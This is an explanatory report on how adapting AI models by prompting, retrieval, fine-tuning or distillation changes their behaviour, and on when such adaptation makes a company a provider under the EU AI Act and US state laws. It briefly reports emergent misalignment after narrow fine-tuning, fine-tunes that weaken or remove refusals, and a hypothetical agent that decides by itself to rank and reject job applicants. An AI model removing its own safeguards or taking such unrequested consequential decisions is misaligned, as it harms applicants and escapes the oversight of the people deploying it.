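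Comparisons between methods can also confuse the effect of the method with the effect of the model. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning as ways to produce 50 behaviours. It used Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning but included GPT-4, a more capable model, as a baseline for prompting. Any advantage from prompting GPT-4 could therefore come from the model rather than the method.

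Sometimes one method turns into another. The self-distillation method in the 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues is a form of context distillation that gives the teacher a worked solution for each request. On questions about the 2025 disasters, it scored 89%, compared with 80% for supervised fine-tuning and 91% for retrieval. The trained model sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, because its weights had kept some of the prompt's effects. The researchers mostly fixed this by ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training.

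The most reliable way to separate the effects of each part is to switch the parts on and off. A system prompt, a document store and an adapter give eight combinations, and a company can send the same requests to all of them. To do this after an incident, the company needs a saved copy of each part as it was at the time, and the provider must still offer the same base model.

### Ranking the four methods

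The table ranks the methods on each property, with 1 for the strongest effect or the easiest task. An equals sign marks a tie, and a question mark means the evidence is thin or conflicting. The ranks are judgements based on the studies described so far, because no experiment has compared all four methods on all these properties.

| Property | Prompting | Retrieval | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
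| Immediate effect: new facts | 1= ? | 1= | 4 | 3 ? |
| Immediate effect: a task learned from examples | 3= ? | 3= ? | 1= ? | 1= ? |
| Persistence across requests | 3= | 3= | 1= | 1= |
| Spread to other tasks | 3 ? | 4 ? | 1= | 1= ? |
| Ease of reversal | 1 | 2 | 3= | 3= ? |
| Ease of tracing an answer to its cause | 2 | 1 | 3 ? | 4 ? |

Prompting shares first place for new facts only if the facts fit in the context. The ranks for reversal apply when the company wants to remove one unwanted effect and keep the rest. Removing all the effects is simple with any method if the company has kept the original model.

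The usual ordering of methods from shallow to deep holds best for how long a change lasts. It also broadly matches how hard a change is to undo, since a company can edit a sentence in a prompt or delete a document but can't remove a single fact from an adapter.

The ordering is a reasonable first guess at how far a change spreads to other tasks, but it has large exceptions. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can cause misaligned behaviour on unrelated tasks, known as emergent misalignment, and researchers have found less of this with prompts. Yet reinforcement learning can leave other abilities almost unchanged, while retrieved documents can weaken a model's refusals, and a few lines of instructions were enough to cause the Grok incidents. Researchers have rarely run the same broad set of tests on prompted, retrieval-based and fine-tuned versions of one model, so exceptions may be more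 common than the table suggests.

A deeper method does not always have a larger immediate effect on behaviour. Retrieval usually works better than simple fine-tuning for new facts, fine-tuning can work better than prompting for judgement, and a light fine-tune may change almost nothing. Fine-tuning and distillation also often overlap, so ordering methods by depth does not separate the two.

A fine-tune lasts only as long as its base model stays available. If a provider retires that model, customers can move their prompts and document stores to another model and retest them, but they can't move the fine-tune.

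## When does modifying a model make a company its provider in the EU?

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act has no article on what happens when another company changes the model.

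Recital 109, in the Act's explanatory introduction, comes closest to answering this question. It limits the obligations for a modified or fine-tuned model to the modification itself. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, point out that this could mean the obligations of the original provider or of whoever does the fine-tuning. They favour the second reading, because the original developer often doesn't know that anyone has fine-tuned its model. If the recital covered only the original provider, a company could fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech and nobody would have to assess the risks of the result. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. Until it does, companies have to work with the European Commission's interpretation, which isn't binding but guides the Commission's enforcement.

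### The Commission's test

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it causes a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP, such as additions and multiplications) used to train it, is more than 10²⁵.

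The Commission uses the compute spent on a modification as an indicator of whether it significantly changes the model. A company normally becomes a provider if its modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

A modifier may not know how much compute was used to train the original model. According to a set of online answers from the European Commission, providers have to record this figure in their documentation for regulators. The separate documentation for companies that build on the model covers its architecture, training data and intended tasks. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure, the threshold becomes one third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other models. The Commission generally regards a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than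 10²³ FLOP.

A company that fine-tunes a model through an API may not count as the modifier. The Commission decides this case by case, and a footnote in its guidelines lists control over the weights as a potentially important factor. Google keeps the weights of the Gemini models that its customers tune, which suggests that Google would remain the provider. Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker can download their trained weights, so the case for treating them as modifiers is stronger. Both conclusions are inferences, because the guidelines contain no worked example. Later answers from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, also link responsibility to operational control, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

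The threshold applies only to companies other than the original provider, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. If a developer trains its own model further, or pays a contractor to do it, the Commission treats the result as the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue.

The current guidelines appear to be those of 18 July 2025, the date on the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes, because it describes the 2025 threshold of 10²³ FLOP and no new rule on modifications. The EU amended the AI Act itself in July 2026. Mayer Brown's summary of the amendments includes delays for high-risk systems, a ban on "nudifier" apps and other changes,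 but none to the duties of companies that modify models.

### Working out the compute

For some large transformer models that are "dense", meaning that they use all their weights for every token, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of weights (parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the three calculations in a training step, each of which takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, per weight for every token.

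Suppose a developer trained a dense model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. Training used 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An insurer then fine-tunes the model on 30 million tokens (perhaps 60,000 letters of 500 tokens each). This takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/170,000 of the threshold.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the number of weights, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. To cross the threshold, the insurer would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens, counting the same letters again on each pass. With LoRA it would need about 7.5 trillion, because LoRA skips roughly a third of the computation per token.

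The table compares this fine-tune with other adaptations. The 8-billion-parameter model in the distillation example also started with 15 trillion tokens of training.

| Adaptation | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt or retrieval, without training | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on letters | 30 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0002% |
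| Distilling into an existing 8-billion-parameter model | 8 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.05% |
| Continued pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model | 20 billion | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 0.13% |
| The threshold for the 70-billion-parameter model | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33.3% |

Companies can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses a chip running at half its peak of 989 trillion operations per second. Eight such chips would finish the insurer's fine-tune in about 53 minutes. Reaching the threshold would take 1,024 of them about 48 days and cost around $2.4 million, at the price Ettinger and colleagues assumed for training Olmo 3. A large company could afford this, but few would have a reason to spend so much on adapting a model.

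If the insurer could not find out or estimate the original model's compute, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply. The insurer would cross it after training on about 79 billion tokens, instead of 5 trillion. Its letters would still fall far short of that, but a large continued pretraining run might not. Estimates can also be off by up to 30%, so a company that reports 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a change to this model could be on either side of the ordinary threshold.

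### How distillation counts

A distilled student can owe much of its ability to a teacher whose training took thousands of times more compute. Whether that compute counts depends partly on the type of model, because the guidelines contain two definitions of training compute. For an ordinary model, only operations that directly contribute to updating its weights count. For a systemic-risk model, or to find out whether a model is one, companies have to add up cumulative compute, which is a broader measure:

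| Operation | Does it count towards cumulative compute? |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | No |
| Generating examples that are not publicly accessible, including discarded ones | Yes |
| Generating examples that are publicly accessible | No |
| Training that produced the student's starting weights | Yes |
| Training the student on the examples | Yes |
| Training a separate model to grade answers | No |
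| Testing the finished model | No |

Generating examples can take more compute than training on them. Suppose a teacher with 70 billion weights writes the 8 billion tokens for the distillation example above. Producing text requires only the prediction, one of the three calculations in a training step, so it takes about 2 × 70 billion × 8 billion, or 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, almost three times as much as training the student. If the company kept only one example in ten to get those 8 billion tokens, it would also have to count the discarded ones, for a total of 1.1 × 10²² FLOP.

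The student here is an ordinary model, so the compute used to generate the examples probably doesn't count towards the one-third test. Even if it did, the whole project would use only 1.6% of the compute that produced the student's starting weights.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a summary from the law firm DLA Piper, says that companies distilling or quantising a large model must take into account the compute used to create the original. The guidelines contradict this for distillation, because they exclude compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". The summary is closer to the text on quantisation, because a quantised model reuses the original's weights. It may also be right for a developer that distils its own model, since the Commission regards a provider's later work on a model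 as part of the same model's lifecycle, but it is wrong as a general rule for companies that distil someone else's model.

The guidelines don't discuss students trained from scratch, so how the rules apply to them has to be inferred. Such a student has none of the teacher's weights, so training it probably doesn't count as modifying the teacher, and the one-third test wouldn't apply. The company has developed a new model and becomes its provider if the model is general-purpose and the company puts it on the EU market. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, just under the Commission's threshold of 10²³, so that student would normally fall outside the rules, however capable its teacher was.

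The Commission can still treat a model below the threshold as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. Hacker and Holweg would go further, arguing that a student model that basically inherits the capabilities of a model above the threshold should count as general-purpose unless evidence shows otherwise.

### What a new provider has to do

For an ordinary model, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. If the insurer did cross the threshold, it would add a description of its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. It would also need a copyright policy and a public summary for the data it used, but not for the original developer's 15 trillion tokens. A modifier based outside the EU has to appoint a representative there. Any modifier that releases its model free of charge under an open-source licence, along with the weights and information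 about the architecture and use, is exempt from the technical documentation and the representative, but still needs the copyright policy and the summary.

If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified version is one too, and the duties are much wider. The new provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model (including with adversarial attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. An earlier draft, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), explicitly required the modifier to carry out a new risk assessment of the whole modified model. The final text leaves out that sentence, but it limits the modifier's duties only for the documentation, the copyright policy and the data summary.

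The draft also had a rule, absent from the final guidelines, for modifications that bring a model's total compute above 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴. Under the draft, the modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model if it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. Under the final guidelines, it's unclear whether anyone would have to assess the systemic risks, because the modifier added only 22% of the original compute, which is below the one-third threshold, and the original model never reached 10²⁵.

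Developers that put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but companies that significantly modify such a model probably don't get the extra time. DLA Piper reads the guidelines this way, and Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) gives the same reading more tentatively.

### Is compute a good measure of change?

The Commission chose compute partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It also wanted to avoid putting a provider's duties on everyone who makes a small change, in line with general EU guidance that a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls". More compute also usually means more training data, the subject of the copyright policy and the public summary.

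A relative threshold is meant to treat large and small models equally. The draft set a fixed threshold of one third of 10²² FLOP, which a company would have reached after training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 8 billion tokens or an 8-billion-parameter model on about 69 billion. Under the final test, the limit is 5 trillion tokens for both models if each was originally trained on 15 trillion tokens. For the larger model, that is more than 600 times the draft limit.

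Models of similar size can have very different limits. In the Commission's annex, a model with 2.5 billion weights was trained on 12 trillion tokens, and one with 1.7 billion weights was trained on 36 trillion. A company could train the first on 4 trillion more tokens and the second on 12 trillion more before exceeding the limit.

Compute is a poor measure of behavioural change. Betley and colleagues caused emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on only 6,000 examples of insecure code. If each example had 500 tokens and the original model was trained on 15 trillion, the threshold would be about 1.7 million times the compute used for their fine-tune. Qi and colleagues found that training on harmless everyday instructions was enough to weaken refusals. The Grok incidents of 2025 involved changes to instructions, which use no training compute.

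Small amounts of compute can also greatly improve a model's abilities, which undermines the assumption that a modification must use a lot of compute to change them significantly. DeepSeek's larger student models became good at competition maths after training on less than 0.1% of 15 trillion tokens. Davidson and colleagues' work on improvements after training that need little compute also supports this.

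The test could also count a minor change as significant. A company that trained a model on 6 trillion more tokens of ordinary web text would cross the threshold even if the resulting model behaved much like the original. Because the threshold is only an indication, the company could still argue that it had made no significant change.

For the same reason, a company could in principle become a provider after a much smaller change. DLA Piper expects this could happen because it has seen small fine-tunes materially change models' capabilities. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes a modifier that becomes a provider after it both crosses the threshold and materially changes the model. The Commission's online answers suggest a narrow reading, stating that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when" they use more than one third of the original compute.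 A company that removes a model's safeguards using little compute therefore has no guarantee of exemption, but the Commission has given little sign that it would treat such a company as a provider.

Williams and colleagues list this as a general weakness of compute thresholds, which fail to cover changes that use little compute but increase risk, such as a small fine-tune that removes safeguards. They also consider such thresholds somewhat arbitrary and open to gaming. A company could stop training just below the threshold, or arrange the work so that it takes less compute.

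Hacker and Holweg accept that compute is a crude measure but think the alternatives are crude too. They propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether a modification introduces or amplifies risks. The original developer would test the base model in general conditions, and the modifier would test the adapted version where it will be used. If a harmful answer appears only in the adapted version, the adaptation probably caused it. The fine-tune on hate speech would clearly call for closer scrutiny, even if it took only an hour.

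Testing for consequences is harder to turn into a clear rule. A company can calculate its compute before it starts fine-tuning, but it can't know all the effects until it has finished, and it may not know which tests to run. In its draft, the AI Office called benchmarks "still too immature" to decide which models are general-purpose, and the same objection would apply to deciding which changes are significant. But a regulator could ask modifiers for something much simpler than a full risk assessment, such as sending the same harmful requests to the model before and after fine-tuning. This would often reveal weakened refusals, which a compute figure can't do.

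Hacker and Holweg argue that a company could become a model's provider without modifying it, by offering it under the company's own name. For example, if PromptCompany offered a model to its staff as "PromptCompany-GPT", the name would suggest that the company stands behind it. They think a made-up name such as "UnicornGPT" would avoid the problem. They borrow this argument from a rule for high-risk systems, and the Commission's guidelines don't adopt it. Under the guidelines, a developer that supplies its model to another company in the EU is the model's provider. Separate rules apply when a company changes the purpose of an AI system.

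### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 by demanding information, evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

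Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports more than 30 recipients. The later date is probably when the requests became public, since *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them at a press briefing that day.

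The requests covered safety and security, copyright, and transparency, and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. TIC's en la Web adds that the requests were for companies that develop models or put them on the market, not for small firms that build products on someone else's API. Mätzler thinks the AI Office now expects providers to have worked out whether their models are general-purpose or pose systemic risk, and to have their documentation ready.

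None of these accounts mentions a fine, or a request to a company that became a provider by modifying someone else's model. That isn't surprising, because the Commission expected few modifications to reach one third of the compute used to train the original model. It included modifiers mainly because it expects modifications to use more compute in future. According to the CADE Project, the AI Office also prefers to start with technical discussions and use its formal powers when those fall short.

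For most companies that adapt models, the new powers are mainly useful for getting information from the original provider. The AI Office has opened a reporting channel where companies that build AI systems on another developer's model can complain if that developer fails to supply the documentation the Act requires.

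## When does adapting a system make it high-risk in the EU?

The one-third compute test applies only to models. The EU AI Act has separate rules for systems built on them, such as chatbots and recruitment tools. Under these rules, a company can take on heavy duties by using a system for a sensitive purpose, even if it does no training.

### What counts as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. The first route covers a system that is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to check that product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For example, the list includes using AI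 to price a person's health insurance, but not using it to write an insurer's customer letters.

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, control the quality of its data, document it, arrange for human oversight, and make sure it is accurate and robust. Before selling the system or using it for the first time, the provider has to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements. A company that builds such a system only for its own staff has the same duties.

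For the uses listed in Annex III, classification depends on the system's intended purpose. This is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

### Three ways to become the provider

Article 25(1) of the Act, in the current version on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, makes another company the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

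- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in use. For example, a recruitment agency might sell a vendor's ranking software under its own logo. The two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

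*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains how Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification. The change must come after the system is on the market or in use, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the original conformity assessment. It must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified system counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, though general EU guidance on products suggests that the provider needn't repeat tests on aspects the change doesn't affect.

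Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and covered them in the original assessment and documentation.

When a company becomes the new provider, the original provider is no longer responsible for that particular system but must still help the new one. Since the amendments of July 2026, Article 25(2) has stated that this help can include technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one.

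### A general assistant that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer licenses a general assistant whose developer has excluded recruitment from its permitted uses. The retailer writes a prompt template that has the assistant turn a job description and a batch of CVs into a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr uses almost the same example and concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c). The assistant is technically unchanged, but the retailer has given it a new purpose, and Annex III lists systems for filtering applications and evaluating candidates as high-risk.

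The other methods lead to the same result. The table compares versions of the tool that rank applicants with versions that use the same method for something else. The right-hand column is based on examples in the European Commission's draft.

| Method | High-risk version | Version that is probably not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A template asks for a ranked shortlist | A template writes emails that confirm receipt of an application |
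| Retrieval | The system compares each CV with the files of successful employees | The system answers new employees' questions about company policies |
| Fine-tuning | The retailer trains the model on past shortlisting decisions | The retailer trains it to write job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has set |
| Distillation | A small model learns to imitate a larger model's scores for applicants | A small model learns to organise information from CVs in a searchable database |

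The two columns differ in how the result of the fine-tuning is used. The fine-tuning itself could use the same number of examples, learning rate and amount of compute in both.

If the retailer uses distillation, it may become a provider without Article 25(1)(c) applying. That provision covers changes to an existing system, whereas a tool built around a new student model is arguably a new system. The retailer would then be its provider because it developed the tool and put it into use under its own name. The same would apply if it built the tool on a model's API instead of on a finished assistant.

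Under the draft, a tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter can override it and makes the final decision, because human involvement can't change a system's purpose. Human oversight is one of the duties that apply once a system is classified as high-risk.

### Changing the tool after its assessment

Once a tool has passed a conformity assessment, later changes can be compared with what the provider assessed. In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a high-risk system that the vendor has assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, connects it to performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. If the vendor didn't anticipate these changes in the original assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification,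 and the retailer would become the provider.

Schnurr also considers smaller changes, where the answer is less clear.

**Added documents.** A new set of documents can affect both parts of the definition. Adding performance reviews, for example, would support a different listed use, managing existing workers, and the vendor never tested the system on that kind of data. Adding next month's job descriptions to the same store would probably be routine, because the vendor must have expected customers to advertise new jobs. But if the retailer extends the tool from entry-level jobs to every job it advertises, including management and accounting jobs, it's unclear whether the purpose has changed. The tool still ranks outside applicants, but for jobs that the assessment did not cover.

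**Retraining on recent applications.** Suppose the HR department regularly retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications. The data are the same kind as before, but the new model may treat some groups of applicants slightly differently. The best protection is a plan in the original assessment that specifies which data the retailer can use and how far accuracy may shift for each group. Retraining within those limits would be a foreseen change. Without a plan, the retailer would have to show that the new model still complies. Using the same training procedure wouldn't be enough to show this because, as the fine-tuning experiments showed, a model's behaviour can change in ways that its training data don't suggest.

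**Changing the cut-off score** involves no new data, code or weights, but it can alter who gets an interview. In an invented example, 20% of men and 10% of women score above 70, while 40% of men and 36% of women score above 60. A woman is then half as likely as a man to be shortlisted at a cut-off of 70, but nine tenths as likely at 60. If the retailer lowers the cut-off from 70 to 60, the gap narrows. If the vendor assessed the tool at 60 and the retailer raises the cut-off to 70, the gap widens. The vendor supplied the setting, so the retailer could argue that the vendor foresaw its use. That argument is much stronger if the vendor tested the tool across the full range of allowed cut-offs.

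In Schnurr's example, the vendor moves the tool to a newer general-purpose model, which makes its predictions significantly more or less accurate. If this wasn't foreseen in the assessment, the change may be substantial, and the vendor would then need a new assessment. Responsibility doesn't move to the retailer, because the vendor is already the provider. A retailer that built its own tool would face the same problem whenever its supplier retired a model, and its prompts might also work less well on the replacement.

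Much therefore depends on how broad the provider's original assessment was. A broad assessment costs the provider more at the start, because it has to test more tasks, settings and model versions, but it leaves customers more room to change the system later without becoming providers themselves.

Changing one system can also affect another that nobody has modified. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second, which uses those scores to set its alarm thresholds, to watch for deterioration afterwards. The first system's vendor makes a planned update that improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarms may become less reliable. The combination has changed, but neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification.

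Schnurr recommends that the Commission publish criteria and lists of changes that do and don't count. The proposed criteria are whether a change creates new risks or significantly affects the system's performance, bias or robustness. Schnurr's list of changes that might count includes fine-tuning, distillation, new data sources, and system prompts that unlock new capabilities, which covers all four methods. Schnurr would generally exclude routine updates, but suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks for many small changes that have added up to a large one.

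These recommendations favour flexibility for companies that update their products often. CERRE, the Brussels think tank that published the paper, has companies and regulators as members. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among those that gave support or input to the series. Schnurr is responsible for the conclusions.

### Assistants without an assessed baseline

A general assistant that has never been classified as high-risk has no conformity assessment, so there is no record of an approved purpose, tested data or accepted error rates to compare a later change against. Article 3(23) is therefore of little use, and whether adapting the assistant makes it high-risk depends on whether someone has changed its purpose under Article 25(1)(c).

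That is easy to answer for a purpose-built ranking tool, but harder when staff use an assistant informally. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. The company never decided to use AI for recruitment. If such use were enough to make the company a provider, many employers would become providers without knowing it.

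Under the Commission's draft, a system that presents facts from a CV without judging them may fall outside the recruitment rules, while one that assesses how well candidates match a job falls within them, so summaries are safer than comparisons. However, the draft classifies systems by their intended purpose, and one recruiter's question doesn't obviously change the purpose of an assistant used by the whole company. The employer's position would be weaker if HR saved that recruiter's prompt and told everyone to use it, because the result would closely resemble the ranking tool in Schnurr's example. A written rule against scoring or ranking applicants, if enforced, would help the employer argue that it had not changed the purpose.

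Teaching raises similar questions. In Schnurr's example, university staff use an assistant to write exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students' work by hand against those answers. Annex III covers systems for evaluating what students have learned. The assistant doesn't process the students' work, but its sample answers could influence every grade.

Agents make it harder still to say who chose the purpose. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear an inbox that contains forty job applications. The agent might decide to rank them, invite the top five to interview and reject the rest, even though nobody deployed it for recruitment. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to such cases because it assumes that a company deliberately chose the new purpose. It isn't clear whether the agent's developer or the manager's employer should be responsible.

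The draft partly addresses agents. It treats linked systems as one if their combined purpose or outputs materially influence a decision about a person, and it applies this rule to agents whose linked actions serve "an intended high-risk purpose". That would cover a group of agents that a company set up to recruit staff. The draft doesn't settle the inbox case, where the agent itself introduced the high-risk task.

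### The Commission's draft and BSA's objection

The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026. Besides explaining the listed uses, it interprets the exemptions in Article 6(3), which are for systems that would otherwise be high-risk under Annex III. A provider can claim an exemption if its system does one of four things:

1. It performs a narrow procedural task, such as scheduling interviews.
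2. It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
3. It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
4. It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions.

The Commission reads these exemptions narrowly. A system that recommends a specific outcome for a case does more than prepare for an assessment. No exemption covers a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work. A tool that scores applicants would normally profile them.

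The most disputed passage concerns general-purpose systems. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies particularly where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable". Excluding them in one sentence of the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them.

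In *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach* (2026), the software industry group BSA objects that this turns a test of intended purpose into a test of capability. It argues that a general-purpose system can do many things, so no provider could technically block every foreseeable high-risk use. BSA wants the Commission to remove the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses. In its view, Article 25 already deals with the problem by making whoever changes the purpose solely responsible as provider.

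BSA has a point about the wording. The draft explains that a foreseeable misuse is, by definition, outside a system's intended purpose, so it is odd to use foreseeability as evidence of what the provider intended. But BSA overstates what the draft requires. The Commission asks providers to describe limits clearly and consistently in all their materials, and that passage does not require them to make every excluded use technically impossible. A developer that advertises its assistant for shortlisting candidates would struggle to claim that it never intended the system for recruitment.

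BSA also objects to how the draft treats components. Suppose one company sells software that converts CVs into a standard format, which would normally be exempt. Another company connects it to a model that ranks applicants. BSA fears that the first company would become responsible for a high-risk system because of a decision it didn't control. One paragraph of the draft supports this concern, since it denies the exemption to a system that forms part of a larger one with material influence on decisions. Another keeps the exemption for functions that are "genuinely separable", but BSA considers that phrase too vague to apply.

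The dispute matters to companies that adapt assistants because Article 25(1)(c) applies only to systems that are not already high-risk. If the developer's materials make its assistant high-risk, the developer must assess it, and a retailer that uses it for recruitment within that assessment may be only a deployer. If the developer excludes recruitment, the retailer that builds the ranking tool becomes the provider. This exclusion can also release the developer from its duty to help under Article 25(2).

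Developers therefore have two reasons to exclude high-risk uses, and the retailer may have to assess a tool without much information about the system underneath. Article 25(4) might help, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts, including AI models, to specify in a written agreement the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Unlike Article 25(2), it has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk uses, but Schnurr says it is unclear whether such a supplier would still have to cooperate under Article 25(4).

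### Missing guidance and later deadlines

The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026. The Commission has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, but does not appear to have published it by early December. Like the Commission's guidelines on models, the final version will not be binding.

The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* shows. In May the Commission said it was still preparing the Article 25 guidelines. Neither set seems to have been published since, so companies have no official examples of when retraining, a new cut-off score or a new underlying model counts as substantial.

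Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules. They apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which give companies a recognised way to show that they comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

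According to Mayer Brown, the rules will cover a system already in use when they start to apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The draft requires systems for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, though Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether the amendments affect the timing for these systems.

If a private retailer starts using its ranking tool in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged, it could stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely. But that would be hard to do for long if the tool runs on a commercial model that its supplier will eventually retire. The Commission has also not yet said whether moving to a new model would count as a significant change in design.

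## How do American and Chinese rules treat modified models?

Congress has passed no general law on AI models, so most American rules for modified models come from the states. California and New York regulate the most powerful models, and Colorado regulates automated decisions about people. Federal rules apply in some fields, such as medical devices. China regulates generative AI services offered to the public.

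### California counts compute

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53*, 2025), ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The count includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies. So a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. If it trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model is covered.

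The result probably changes if a different company does the extra training. SB 53 places its duties on a "frontier developer", a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. In this example, the original developer stopped just short of the threshold, and the second company used only a fifth of it. On the plainest reading, neither has any duties, even though the finished model is just as powerful. A regulator could argue that the compute from the original run counts toward the second company's total, but the definition refers to what "the person has used".

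The same definition protects companies that fine-tune a model already above the threshold. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether New York's law, which has the same definition, covers them. Nearly all of them should fall outside it. An insurer fine-tuning a model on its own letters would use about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the threshold is almost eight million times that number.

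California's legislature meant to spare such companies. In its findings, it mentions avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepts that their models may one day need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that.

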